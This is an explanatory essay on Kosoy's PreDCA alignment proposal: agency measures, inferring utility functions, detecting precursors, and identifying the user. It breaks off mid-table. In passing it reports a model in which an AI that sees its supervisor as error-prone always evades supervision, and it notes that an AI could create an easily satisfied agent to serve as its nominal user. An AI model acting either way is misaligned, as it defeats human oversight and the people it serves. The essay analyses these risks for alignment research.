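### Where the agent ends

To swap one policy for another, the AI has to know what counts as G's inputs and outputs. In carado's *PreDCA*, ⌈G⌉ is the agent's Cartesian boundary, which separates it from the rest of the world. In Kosoy and Appel's article, ⌈G⌉ specifies, for each possible history, the program or small group of programs whose outputs encode the agent's action. The two readings are compatible, because such a list determines the agent's inputs and outputs. But the resulting boundary separates computations and gives no special status to Ana's skin.

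The brackets also keep descriptions of selfish goals short. Kosoy and Appel contrast maximizing one's own happiness, which depends on who the agent is, with maximizing Alice's, which doesn't. Because U can refer to ⌈G⌉, "my own comfort" is a brief description that fits both Ana and her neighbour. Without the brackets, the AI would have to include a description of Ana in her goal and count every bit of it toward the goal's length.

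*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* proposes an "agent detector" so that engineers would not have to draw the boundary by hand. The detector would take a hypothesis about the universe and return all the agents in it, by combining the test for running programs with a measure of agency. Ana's right hand, for instance, would score low because its policy, contracting when nerve signals arrive, is too simple. The program that produces those signals should score much higher.

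Candidates larger than a single person are harder to rule out. Ana and her diary together keep more appointments than Ana alone, so the pair might well outscore her, and so might the company she works for. A detector that returns several agents could include all three, and the AI would then need some other reason to prefer Ana. Kosoy says she doesn't know how agent detection would turn out for humans and would like to combine the theory with brain science once the theory is more mature.

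### Thoughts as actions

Kosoy argued in 2022 that g is much less behaviourist than its dependence on a policy suggests. The policy covers more than outward behaviour, because the agents in her framework have access to a computer, which she calls the envelope. Running a program on it is an action and seeing the result is an observation, so both are part of the policy. In that sense, she wrote, the policy reflects the agent's "conscious thoughts". *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* speculates that a suitable version of ADAM might treat some of a person's inner life in a similar way, as input and output through an internal interface.

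Two diners leave the same tip, but one first works out what the waiter earns in an evening, while the other works out what the rest of the table will think. An observer who saw only the money would have to attribute the same goal to both. If these calculations count as actions, the diners have different policies, and the AI can attribute different utility functions to them.

The AI needs a rule that connects actions with programs and observations with results. Kosoy and Appel write this rule as a relation, C. If one of Ana's actions means "work out 17 × 24", then observing "408" next is consistent with that program's output, and observing "418" is not.

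The AI could abuse such a rule by attributing thoughts to things that have none. With a complicated enough C, it could interpret a stone warming in the sun as performing a long calculation. Kosoy suggested two safeguards. One, which she mentioned only as a possibility, is to lower the score according to the complexity of C. The other is to require that the universe actually runs any computation the agent supposedly performs, which the AI can check with the bridge transform. For example, an interpretation in which Ana surveys a billion chess positions in a few seconds fails if nothing in the physical world depends on those positions.

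Kosoy considered this second condition necessary but possibly too weak, because the computation might be running somewhere without causing what the agent observes. Ana might guess that 17 × 24 is 408 while a till in the next room works it out, and the condition alone would not show that Ana hadn't done the calculation.

### Programs that behave alike

Even with the boundary fixed, infinitely many programs would have produced everything Ana has done so far, and they differ in what they would do next. According to carado's *PreDCA*, the AI should choose the most agent-like of them, the one with the highest g − K(U).

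Suppose Ana has never been in a flood. Two programs match her past behaviour, but in a flood one would have her take her family upstairs and the other would have her wander around the kitchen. The first has the better policy for keeping her family safe, so it scores higher on that goal and the AI adopts it as its model of Ana. This is a sensible way to infer what she wants, but a less reliable way to predict what she would do, because it favours programs that may be more competent than she is in untested situations. If she would panic in a flood, the AI has the wrong program but could still have the right goal.

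Other programs give the same output as each other on every possible input. Long multiplication and repeated addition always return the same product, and Ana's policy likewise has many implementations whose outputs never differ. If the AI knows that two programs are equivalent in this way, the agency score can't distinguish them, because they have the same policy and serve every goal equally well. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* acknowledges that PSI needs some way to break such ties and suggests that description complexity will probably do it, which would favour the shorter program. The two diners' programs are not tied in this way, because the diners' sums are part of what they do, so the programs' outputs already differ.

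## Whether behaviour determines a single utility function

Once the AI has found Ana's program, it knows what she would do in every situation. It still has to infer a utility function from that policy, and the agency score doesn't reliably distinguish a slip from a preference. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that even complete knowledge of what people do isn't enough to determine what they want.

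### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, gives a number to each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, biases and blind spots. The pair (p, R) fits Ana if p(R) = π, where π is her policy. They assume that the observer already knows π perfectly, as PreDCA's AI would, so watching her for longer wouldn't help.

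Every reward function R fits Ana's behaviour if we choose the right planner, such as one that ignores its input and always produces π. Her behaviour therefore doesn't restrict R. This matters because the AI has no safe policy to fall back on. A theorem that Armstrong and Mindermann take from Everitt and colleagues implies that, whatever policy the AI adopts, some reward function makes that policy's regret (its shortfall from the best achievable result) at least half the maximum possible.

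The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. But three absurd pairs are among the simplest that fit:

- Ana wants nothing, and her planner produces π regardless.
- Ana wants to do exactly what she does, and she is perfectly rational.
- Ana wants to avoid exactly what she does, and she is perfectly irrational.

A short program can build each of these pairs from π, so each takes only a few more bits than π. No fitting pair can be much shorter than π, because applying p to R gives π. Reversing the sign of both parts of the correct pair gives another fitting pair of nearly the same length. For example, "Ana wants her son to be safe and is fairly good at protecting him" becomes "Ana wants her son to come to harm and is terrible at arranging it".

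These results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the correct pair is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the correct pair is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how far each of Ana's choices falls short of her goals. This includes details like why an irrelevant number sways people more when they buy chocolate than when they buy wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who understand each other's motives must share "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about goals and rationality that nobody could learn from observation alone.

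### Kosoy's reply and the definition of ADAM

Kosoy agrees that every policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that rewards following exactly that policy, but disputes that this contrived function is as good an explanation as any other. Armstrong and Mindermann compare explanations by their total length, whereas ADAM, like the 2022 score, rewards behaviour that is hard to match and subtracts the length of the goal's description.

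*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* defines it as

g(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ],

where the minimum covers every policy π′ that does at least as well as π, meaning that

E_M[U | π′] ≥ E_M[U | π].

U can be any computable function that gives each infinite sequence of actions and observations a number between 0 and 1. M is the reference machine, a universal programming language that represents the agent's beliefs: the agent finds a hypothesis plausible if it has a short description in M. The expected utilities use the simplicity prior for M. A separate, fixed language measures K, and K(U, M) is the length of the shortest program that specifies both the goal and the beliefs. (Strictly, "max" should be a supremum, since there may be no single best pair.)

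So for each combination of goal and beliefs, one takes the length in bits of the shortest policy that does at least as well as Ana's and subtracts the bits needed to describe the combination. Her score is the largest result. Including M allows odd beliefs to explain odd behaviour. If Ana touches wood before every flight, she may value touching wood or think it prevents crashes, and either explanation takes some bits to describe.

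Kosoy lists four properties:

- AIXI's score is infinite, because in general no program of finite length does as well as AIXI.
- A computable policy scores at most K(π), up to a constant. One can read the score as the number of bits in the policy's description that contribute to its agency.
- Some computable policies have arbitrarily high scores that are close to this limit, so nearly all of their bits contribute.
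- Changing the fixed language changes the score by at most a constant. An older intelligence measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter has no comparable guarantee.

ADAM is closely related to the 2022 score with a simplicity prior. That score uses the total probability of all the policies that do as well as the agent's. The shortest of them alone contributes about 2^(−K(π′)), so the total is at least that large, and the score can't exceed ADAM by more than a constant. Whether the two are equal up to a constant is an open problem. Kosoy slightly prefers ADAM because she doesn't know whether the third property holds for this version of the 2022 score.

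### What happens to the absurd goals

Applying ADAM to Armstrong and Mindermann's examples means holding Ana's beliefs fixed and counting only the bits in her goal. Suppose her policy takes 1,000 bits and her real goal takes 50, as in the brain-copy example, and the shortest policy that serves this goal as well as hers does takes 600.

| Goal attributed to Ana | Shortest policy that does as well | Bits in the goal | Score |
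|---|---|---|---|
| Her real goal | 600 | 50 | 550 |
| Doing exactly what she does | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Nothing | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Avoiding exactly what she does | about 0 | 1,000 | −1,000 |
| The opposite of her real goal | 5 | 51 | −46 |

Like the copy of Ana's brain, the contrived goal scores about zero because stating it takes as many bits as it gains. The mirror-image goal fails because Ana is so bad at harming her son that a policy of doing nothing would do at least as well, and that policy is very short.

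ADAM gets these results by assuming that agents tend to be good at achieving their goals. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms this is a normative assumption, since no observation of Ana could rule out that she wants to do harm and always fails. Kosoy's measure is therefore compatible with their theorem. Simplicity doesn't pick out a sensible goal by itself, but adding an assumption of competence rules out the absurd ones.

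Systematic biases are harder to deal with. Suppose Ana pays more for wine whenever she has just seen a large number, and this habit takes 30 bits to describe. If we add it to her goal, the goal gets 30 bits longer. The shortest policy that does as well gets only about 30 bits longer too, because we can attach the habit to the 600-bit policy. So the longer goal can match the original but can't beat it by more than a constant.

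A goal gains points only if it takes less to describe than the actions that serve it. "Keep my son safe" is short, but serving it involves many different precautions. This is a sensible way to separate aims from reflexes, but it would also count some compulsions as aims. A person with an addiction may find ingenious ways to get a drug while wishing they didn't want it, and ADAM would treat the ingenuity as evidence of a goal.

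### Capable agents with short descriptions

Like the perfect chess player, other powerful planners can look simple when computing time is free. The comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that raised this problem for ADAM considers a program that approximates AIXI by brute force, with a number n that controls how thorough it is. Its length is roughly

C + K(U) + K(n),

where C is the length of the general planning algorithm. The Ackermann function grows so fast that its value at (4, 4) is already far too large to write out in digits. If n is the value at (k, k), we can specify it with about log k bits. The program can then be almost unimaginably thorough and still be short, and the commenter estimated that its ADAM score would be at most about 2C + log k. The argument is heuristic and allows for exceptions.

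The same reasoning limits Ana's score. A thorough enough planner would serve her real goal better than she does, so it belongs to the set of policies that do at least as well. Her score for that goal therefore can't be much more than C + log k. The 600-bit policy in the table could be this planner, with 540 bits of planning algorithm, 50 bits of goal and 10 bits for k. The 550 bits would then mostly reflect the length of a planning algorithm and give little information about Ana.

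Kosoy regarded this version of ADAM as a toy model and ultimately wants to replace K with a measure based on a "frugal universal prior". This would be a simplicity prior rich enough to describe the real world but limited to hypotheses for which an agent can feasibly find a good plan. Constructing one is one of the main open problems in her research programme.

### The uniqueness conjecture

Even without the absurd goals, several sensible ones might remain. Kosoy began with an easy case, in which the agent's beliefs are known and only the utility function U varies. The candidates are then the utility functions with the highest or near-highest scores. She expects a stable answer for a highly agentic policy but not for a rock.

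She then simplified further by considering an agent with an infinite score that behaves exactly as AIXI would for some computable utility function. She conjectured that if one policy is AIXI's policy for both U₁ and U₂, then the two functions are locally equivalent. This means that around any history there are constants α > 0 and β such that

U₁ = αU₂ + β

for all histories that share a long enough beginning with it. Rescaling a utility function in this way doesn't change which gambles an agent prefers, so one could hardly ask for a closer match.

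In *All of Frank_R's Comments + Replies*, Frank_R asked Kosoy whether one could also square a utility function without changing the best policy. She said no, because squaring changes expected values and so changes the choice between gambles. Frank_R also asked about small changes far from anything the agent does. In Go, for example, giving a weird board position a utility of −1.01 instead of −1 shouldn't affect the winning strategy. Kosoy replied that this made the conjecture, as stated, "obviously false". If U₂ is the same as U₁ except that it is 0 after some action the agent never takes, the agent still has no reason to take that action, because 0 is the lowest possible utility. Its policy is therefore optimal for both functions. But U₁ can vary after that action while U₂ stays constant, so the two functions aren't locally equivalent.

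Suppose Ana would never choose to move abroad. Her policy might fit both a utility function that ranks foreign cities and one that gives them all 0. The difference would start to matter if a flood destroyed her town and the AI had to help her choose among those cities.

Kosoy suggested several fixes. One was to require the two functions to agree only on histories that the agent's policy can produce, though she noted this might not be enough for an AI meant to do better than the person it learns from. Another was to require the policy to be optimal even after actions it would never take, but she didn't know how to extend this to imperfect agents. She also suggested restricting the reward functions to a special class, or letting utility depend only on observations.

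A later comment showed that the restriction to observations doesn't work by itself. In the counterexample there are two actions and two observations, and utility depends on k, the number of times the first observation appears before the second one does:

U₁ = 1 − 2^(−k) and U₂ = 1 − 3^(−k).

Under a suitable simplicity prior, the first action makes the first observation more likely. Always taking the first action is then optimal for both functions, because both assign higher utility to a longer run. For the functions to be equivalent near the endless run, the constant α would have to equal (3/2)^k for every large k, which is impossible because (3/2)^k changes with k.

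The two functions can rank the same options differently. For example, the agent might have to choose between a certain run of 1 and a gamble with a 70% chance of a run of 2 and a 30% chance of no run at all. Under U₁, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.525 and the certain run 0.5, so the agent should gamble. Under U₂, the gamble has an expected utility of about 0.62 and the certain run about 0.67, so it should take the certain run. We can't tell from the agent's original policy which option it would prefer, because this choice never came up.

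The policy in this counterexample is very simple, so its score is finite, and the counterexample doesn't refute a version of the conjecture limited to agents with infinite scores. The commenter suspected that this version fails too but didn't find an example. In a note on the original conjecture, Kosoy says only that other versions might be true.

### Results from inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that infers rewards from behaviour, usually rewards for individual steps in a known environment. The field has proofs about what behaviour can reveal. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the basic result that an expert's behaviour determines the reward function only up to a "potential" that depends on the state. For example, if we gave Ana 3 extra points whenever she reached the bus stop and took them away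 when she left, her total for the journey would stay the same, and so would her best choice.

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a formula for the whole family of such rewards. It assumes an agent that chooses better actions more often but keeps some randomness:

r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) + ν_t(s) − γ E[ν_{t+1}(s′)].

Here s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state, and γ the discount on future rewards. Any ν that is zero at the end gives rewards that produce the same behaviour.

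Much of this ambiguity is harmless for PreDCA, because its utility functions apply to whole histories and the bus-stop points cancel out over a journey. But the formula subtracts the expected value of ν in the next state rather than its actual value, so the points cancel only on average, and only in the environment used to calculate the expectation. In a different environment, two rewards from the same family can favour different actions.

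Another gap applies fully to PreDCA. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in a fixed environment, behaviour also leaves the reward undetermined in situations that the agent reaches with probability zero. This gap is behind Kosoy's first counterexample. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that watching an agent in environments with sufficiently different dynamics allows the inferred rewards to transfer to new environments. PreDCA has an advantage here because Ana's program determines her response to every possible input, so the AI can consider any number of environments. However, considering more environments doesn't show which of her responses are mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument already assumes complete knowledge of her policy.

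What the AI can learn from Ana's mistakes depends on the kind she makes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches someone still discovering what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. The paper first assumes only that the viewer's average regret shrinks to zero. The observer can then learn that thrillers are the viewer's best choice, but no method guarantees learning anything more, such as whether comedy is a close second or a distant last.

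They then assume that the viewer still sometimes chooses worse options, but chooses an option less often the worse it is, with a fixed formula linking frequency to reward. A simple method that matches rewards to observed frequencies can then recover the full reward function, once its total is fixed by convention. The viewer's lapses are informative because the observer knows the rule that generates them. This supports Armstrong and Mindermann's point that the inferred reward depends heavily on assumptions about the planner.

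ADAM has no such rule for lapses. It treats sensible exploration as competent behaviour because it evaluates a policy by its expected utility under the agent's beliefs, not with hindsight. But a perfect agent makes no lapses, so the AI has to learn the strength of the agent's preferences from the gambles it accepts and refuses. Kosoy's conjecture depends on a universal prior containing enough of these gambles, and in the two-observation counterexample the prior contains too few. For imperfect agents like Ana, Kosoy expects some inaccuracy regardless, since she thinks the inference becomes nearly perfect only as the score goes to infinity.

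### Whether people have utility functions

So far we have assumed that Ana has a utility function. Many people object that humans don't have one, often citing experiments in which people choose inconsistently. Kosoy finds this unconvincing. She suspects that much of the research doesn't replicate, and she points out that people who learn about an irrational habit tend to change it if the effort is worthwhile. She therefore prefers to attribute inconsistency to limited information and computing power, small errors, or noise rather than to people's values.

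This is plausible for arithmetic mistakes, which nearly everyone recognizes once they see them. It is less clear for the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate expected-utility theory. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Slovic and Tversky, who found that people disagreed about which answers were rational and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. These changes of mind fit Kosoy's view, but they also mean that what someone recognizes as a mistake can depend on which arguments they have heard.

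Kosoy's other answer is that alignment is a normative problem from the start. When we ask whether an AI is good for us, or which AI we should build, we already assume that we have values and can choose according to them. That assumption needn't be exactly true to be useful. She compares it to the sun's centre of mass, which astrophysicists use even though it has no precise definition, because it isn't clear which particles belong to the sun.

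The argument works well against someone who says both that people have no values and that an AI would be bad for them. But it doesn't show that those values form a single utility function. Ana could judge that medicine and music are both better careers for her than fraud, without considering the two equal or being able to rank one above the other. She could still make sense of the claim that an AI is bad for her.

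*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) considers a person who must choose between options they can't compare. They may choose differently on different occasions, and an AI that assumes complete preferences will interpret this as random error. In the paper's model, an AI that sees its supervisor as error-prone and has no uncertainty of its own always evades supervision. Forcing Ana's preferences into a single ranking could therefore make the AI too confident that it knows better than she does.

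The comparison with the sun is also limited, because astronomers get almost the same centre of mass whether or not they include the sun's outermost gas, while two utility functions that fit Ana's life equally well can recommend very different actions to an AI with far more options than she ever had. The two functions for runs of observations, for example, did so with a single new gamble. An approximate utility function is good enough only if the reasonable approximations agree in the situations where the AI will use them, and no theorem yet guarantees that they do.

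### Conflicting and unfinished preferences

A utility function over whole histories can account for changing tastes, such as Ana preferring sweets at age six and olives at forty. The difficulty arises when her preferences at two different times conflict over the same choice.

Suppose she discounts the future hyperbolically, dividing the value of anything by one plus the number of hours until it arrives. Staying in bed at 6 a.m. is worth 6, and the good mood she gets at 7 a.m. from a run is worth 10. At 10 p.m. the night before, bed counts for 6/9, or about 0.67, and the run for 10/10, or 1, so she sets her alarm. At 6 a.m., bed counts for 6 and the run for 10/2, or 5, so she turns the alarm off.

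Schrage (2026), in *Whose Ally Is Your Agent*, describes this kind of conflict as a game among a person's selves, in which an AI assistant takes sides whether or not anyone intended it to. An assistant that books an impulsive meeting has helped the impulsive self against the strategic one, and Schrage asks what authority it has to do so.

Kosoy accepts that the theory may have to be extended to cover people made up of several agents, or preferences that change over time. She also thinks it might work as it is, because the agents may behave as one through superrationality, which is cooperation among agents who know they reason alike. She prefers to start with the simplest model and add complications only once that model is well understood and clearly inadequate. She doesn't think philosophical argument can settle the matter, and she wants to compare the finished theory with intuition and cognitive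 science.

Ana's alarm suggests that the cooperation is incomplete. Evening Ana and morning Ana reason alike and have had years to agree on, say, three runs a week. If they had kept to a deal like that, one utility function might describe them both. Since they haven't, ADAM would tend to favour whichever goal she pursues by more elaborate means. This is probably the evening goal if she puts the alarm across the room and pays for a running club. Most people would approve of this result, but ADAM would reach it by measuring ingenuity, which doesn't answer Schrage's question about authority.

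Some preferences may not exist until someone asks about them. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that it is unrealistic to assume that users already have well-formed preferences, and that AI agents should help people construct them. PreDCA can accommodate part of this, because Ana's program determines how she would make up her mind if someone talked her through the options. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite survey research in which changing the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values. If Ana would prefer the coast after one conversation and the mountains after another, both responses are part of her policy, and the AI needs another rule to decide which one counts.

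## Detecting precursors and singling out the user

The example so far has assumed that the AI knows which program is Ana's. In practice, the agency score would pick out every agent in the universe, including her neighbours, their dogs and any agents on other planets, and the AI would have to find her among them. Kosoy's 2022 outline narrows the candidates to agents that could have prevented the AI from existing.

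### Who could have stopped the AI

Let G be the AI and H some other agent that exists under the hypothesis Θ. H is a precursor of G if, for some policy σ, G's source code does not run when we impose "H follows σ" on Θ.

Imposing σ means keeping only the possibilities in which H's outputs agree with it, as when the AI works out an agency score.

Say Ana is the engineer who starts the AI by pressing a button. She is a precursor because one of her possible policies is to go home without pressing it. Her cat is one too, because it could have chewed through the power cable. H counts as a precursor if some policy of H's would have stopped the AI, even if H would never have followed it, so the cat qualifies even if it has no interest in cables. Distant aliens in the hypothesis also qualify if they could have invaded Earth before Ana was born, but not if they were too far away for anything they did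 to reach Earth.

A backup plan rarely changes whether someone counts as a precursor. If Ana's colleague Ben would have pressed the button in her place, she couldn't have prevented the AI from running by going home, but she could have by smashing the computer.

Copies of the AI are harder to handle. In IBP, a program counts as running if the universe computes it anywhere. Suppose a laboratory that Ana can't influence is about to start the same code. The code will then run whatever policy she follows, so she isn't a precursor if the definition is taken literally. One possible fix is to consider whether the code runs on particular inputs, such as the view of Ana's office. Kosoy left some complications of this sort for later, including how to treat an agent that exists only with a certain probability.

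The test also needs a way to express that a program is not running, but the original bridge transform never rules out that a program runs. With that transform, the test can show at most that the highest probability of the AI not running would rise from 0 to 1 if Ana went home, which is enough to flag her. Roughly speaking, the "conservative" bridge transform in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* keeps only the largest sets of assignments that the physical history leaves open, so a program connected to nothing definitely doesn't run.

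The same article proves that if a hypothesis has the AI running exactly when Ana's program returns "press", it must also have Ana's program running, at least in part. So no hypothesis can make the AI's existence depend in this way on the choice of a person who isn't there.

### Agents that the AI creates

Suppose the AI later builds a robot to tidy Ana's office. The AI doesn't impose any policy on itself when it looks for precursors, so the hypothesis still allows histories in which it never builds the robot. The robot's program therefore doesn't count as running, and the AI has no reason to check whether the program is a precursor.

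Kosoy notes that this holds for any agent whose existence depends on the AI's policy. It would also apply to a child whose parents met because the AI introduced them.

PreDCA needs this exclusion even though it has a separate method for finding the user. Without the exclusion, the AI could create a new agent that is much easier to satisfy than Ana, such as one with a single wish that takes no effort to grant, and make that agent the nominal user.

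### When the hypothesis already says that Ana built the AI

The definition fails in what should be the easiest case, where Θ specifies with certainty that Ana pressed the button. Imposing "Ana goes home" then leaves no possibilities to examine, as with the question about the missed bus, so the test doesn't detect Ana even though she built the AI.

Kosoy pointed out this gap when she first proposed the definition. She calls this kind of what-if question a "hard counterfactual". An AI can safely keep the Knightian uncertainty it needs about its own future actions, but it can't assume its hypotheses leave as much uncertainty about Ana.

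Leaving her choice open in Θ causes a different problem. The AI plans for the worst case, which is now that Ana goes home and the AI never runs. Nothing the AI does can improve that outcome, so the hypothesis stops influencing its decisions, much as if the evidence had refuted it.

Kosoy gave two reasons why the gap might be harmless. Hypotheses that fix Ana's choice might take so many extra bits to describe that they carry almost no weight. Or Ana's choice might depend on how she expects the AI to behave. This resembles Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a box only if it expects the player to leave a second box alone. If Ana starts the AI only when she expects it to behave well, Θ can leave her choice open while the AI's policy determines it, and the test works. But the point about complexity is a guess, and the Newcomb argument covers only creators who consider how the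 AI will behave, which excludes Ana's great-grandparents.

She therefore proposed a "soft counterfactual". It uses coarsenings of Θ, which are less specific hypotheses that allow everything Θ allows and more besides. The AI proceeds as follows:

1. Take the whole part of the simplicity prior that consists of coarsenings of Θ.
2. Impose H's alternative policy on this mixture.
3. Renormalize what remains, scaling it up so that its probabilities can again add up to 1.

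The calculation for Ana might look like this, with made-up description lengths. Θ appears in the table because it is trivially a coarsening of itself.

| Hypothesis | Bits | If Ana goes home | Share after renormalizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana pressed the button (Θ) | 10 | Nothing remains | 0 |
| Ana might not have pressed it, and the AI needed her | 12 | The AI doesn't run | 8/9 |
| Ana might not have pressed it, and a timer would have started the AI anyway | 15 | The AI runs | 1/9 |

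Θ drops out, and the other two have weights of 2^(−12) and 2^(−15), a ratio of 8 to 1. So if Ana had gone home, there is about an 89% probability that the AI would not have run. She is a precursor if we accept 89% as enough.

We can also add a vaguer coarsening, under which Ana might have gone home and anything might have followed. It could well be shorter than the two detailed stories, so we give it 11 bits. The weights are then in the ratio 16 to 8 to 1, and the probability that the AI doesn't run lies anywhere from 8/25 (32%) to 24/25 (96%). Whether Ana qualifies depends on which end of the range the test uses. Vague hypotheses are often short, so this could happen a lot.

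The conservative bridge transform complicates the test further. Under the original transform, a less specific hypothesis always gives a less specific answer. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* shows that this isn't true of the conservative one. Given total ignorance about how programs relate to physics, it gives the definite answer that they are unrelated. With a vague enough coarsening, the result would then be that the AI doesn't run no matter what Ana does, and she would wrongly look like a precursor. To prevent this, the test would have to check both that the AI runs when she presses the button and that it doesn't run when she goes home.

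No theorem yet shows that the soft counterfactual finds the agents we would recognize as precursors. Kosoy listed "major conceptual holes" in the definition among her main worries about PreDCA. She thought informal analysis could help, but that to be really confident in it we would need more mathematics on how several agents interact in IBP.

### Sorting the precursors

Even a perfect test for precursors would return a huge and mixed crowd. The 2022 proposal sorts them with a classifier that has three labels:

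- Benign: humans, whose values the AI may go on to infer.
- Malign: agents of the kind that would simulate the AI's surroundings in order to manipulate it. If the AI finds one, it discards the hypothesis.
- Irrelevant: non-human agents that really are in the AI's past, such as Ana's cat. The AI ignores them.

The classifier can miss some simulators, as long as most of the false simulation hypotheses, weighted by probability, contain at least one precursor that it labels malign. Labeling an ordinary precursor malign is a worse mistake, because a single such error makes the AI reject a true hypothesis about its universe.

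Kosoy's short outline has the AI discard a hypothesis if any precursor is definitely not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. If real aliens could have invaded Earth, that rule would discard the true hypothesis. Her fuller description avoids this by treating non-humans in the AI's real past as irrelevant. But the AI is still trying to find out what is real, so it has to distinguish real aliens from simulators by their characteristics. This is hard because aliens who can cross interstellar space and simulators who can fake a whole world would presumably both be very capable and own enormous computers.

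Kosoy suggested several inputs, including the agency score and a measure of an agent's computing power. A cat should score lower than a human on agency, and a simulator should have far more computing power than a human. She also suggested using a very rough model of human cognition based on neuroscience, and whatever engineers know about existing AIs.

She also admitted that she had no concrete plan for building a good enough classifier, because that requires knowledge from outside computer science. *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* describes this step as "throw every method you have at the problem", in contrast to the rest of the proposal, which depends on a single mathematical formalization.

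### Measuring who is close to the AI

Even a flawless classifier would select every human who could have prevented the AI, most of whom are dead, rather than Ana alone. Kosoy's method singles her out because she and the AI affect each other quickly and in detail.

To measure how much one agent affects another, the AI imagines the first agent acting at random for a while and calculates how much the other agent's observations would reveal about those actions. The measure is mutual information:

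I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log2 [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

where X is the action, Y is the observation, and the sum covers every combination of the two. Suppose the AI displays one of eight symbols at random. If Ana reads the symbol without error, her observation carries 3 bits about it. If Ben is standing too far away to tell more than whether it is a letter or a digit, and four of the symbols are letters, he gets 1 bit. Someone in another city who hears nothing about it gets none.

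The actions have to be random because ordinary correlations can mislead. Ana and a stranger across town may both leave home at eight every morning because their trains run at the same time. Knowing when one of them leaves tells us a lot about when the other does, but if Ana rolled a die to choose her departure time, the stranger's wouldn't change. Random actions can also provide information that habits don't, since Ana's actual typing would carry no information if she typed the same greeting every day. Nobody has to roll a die, because the AI randomizes the actions within its hypotheses. When it randomizes Ana's actions, though, it again imposes behaviour that a hypothesis may rule out, so this method also needs something like the soft counterfactual.

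The AI then uses timing to single out the user. It finds the points on other agents' timelines that its first actions can affect, which form a cone spreading into the future. It also picks a time t soon after it starts and finds the points from which other agents can affect what it observes by t, which form a cone reaching into the past. An agent in both cones has had time to observe the AI and affect it in return. Ana can read the screen and frown at the camera within a second or so. Her sister in another city needs several minutes and a phone call, and an alien four light years away needs at least eight years. As a first approximation, the user is the precursor who enters both cones at the smallest t.

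Under that rule, the AI might pick Ana's cat instead of Ana, because the cat could react to the computer's first beep before she has finished reading a word. The classifier would have to rule out the cat. Kosoy also proposed a refinement that relies less on speed. Engineers fix t at a value by which only the user should have completed the loop, and the AI raises the amount of mutual information it requires until only one agent is left in both cones. An agent has to meet this threshold in both directions, so the direction with less mutual information determines whether it qualifies. Kosoy expected the user to see nearly everything the AI displays. She was less sure how much information the AI would receive from the user, because no camera records every nerve signal leaving a person's brain.

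### Causation between programs

Mutual information measures how strongly one agent affects another. Kosoy also proposed a definition of what it means for one program to affect another at all, which uses the bridge transform twice:

1. Apply the transform to Θ to find out which programs run.
2. Choose the programs to be explained, such as the AI's, and call this set Q. Keep only the record of which outputs of Q are fixed and which are open.
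3. Treat this record as if it were the physical state, and apply the transform again.

A program that counts as running after step 3 is one whose output affects which programs in Q run. If Q contains every program, the procedure returns just the programs that are running, because Kosoy and Appel showed that repeating the transform adds nothing new.

The definition also covers effects on what the AI observes. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that each program is paired with its input, so affecting what the AI sees affects which computations the universe runs. If Ana waves, the universe runs the AI's program on the input "Ana waves" instead of "Ana sits still".

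Suppose Ana's program returns 1 if she presses the button and 0 if she doesn't, and the AI's program returns a single bit, which appears on a screen if the computer is on. If she doesn't press the button, the screen stays blank, so the AI's output is open and its record reads "open". If she does, the screen shows the bit, so the output is fixed and the record reads "0" or "1". Since the record depends on what Ana's program returns, her program affects the AI's.

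Now suppose that a timer starts the computer and that Ana's button only lights a lamp. Whether the record for the AI is "0" or "1" doesn't depend on what she does. Her program is still running, because the lamp depends on it, but it has no effect on the AI's program.

The first of these examples works with the conservative bridge transform but fails with the original one. The original never rules out that a program runs, so it allows the record "0" even when Ana hasn't pressed the button. That record is compatible with both of her choices, so her influence doesn't show up in the result. Kosoy proposed the definition in 2022, before the conservative transform existed.

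She was also unsure how to carry out step 2, because there are two natural ways to extract the record. They give different results for entangled programs, like the pair whose lamp lights only when their outputs agree. Suppose the lamp is lit. If the AI ignores the first program, the second program's output is undetermined. If the AI instead holds the first program at its true output, the second program's output is determined, and the second program counts as running.

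### One person and one AI in a room

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* illustrates user identification with an AI that starts up in a room with one person. The person can see everything the AI writes on a terminal, and a camera shows the AI much of what the person does. During the AI's early history, this creates a short, tight causal loop between them, and the AI has no such loop with any other agent. The same causal analysis shows when the AI begins to influence the user, so the AI can infer her values using only what she was like before that point.

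The 2022 method chose whichever agent was closest. In a later exchange with Soto, Kosoy replaced this with a fixed threshold, so that every agent with a tight enough loop counts as a user. The 2023 specification has the AI discard any hypothesis with several users or none. The fixed threshold makes it harder for a false hypothesis to displace Ana by placing a simulator slightly closer to the AI than she is. Ana and the simulator would both count as users, so the AI would discard the hypothesis.

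It also depends heavily on where the threshold is set. Suppose Ana is at the keyboard, Ben is by the door, and their colleague Carla is at home reading a live copy of the AI's output. The AI displays one of eight symbols at random, and each person makes one of eight movements at random.

| Person | Bits from the AI to the person | Bits from the person to the AI | Weaker direction |
|---|---|---|---|
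| Ana | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
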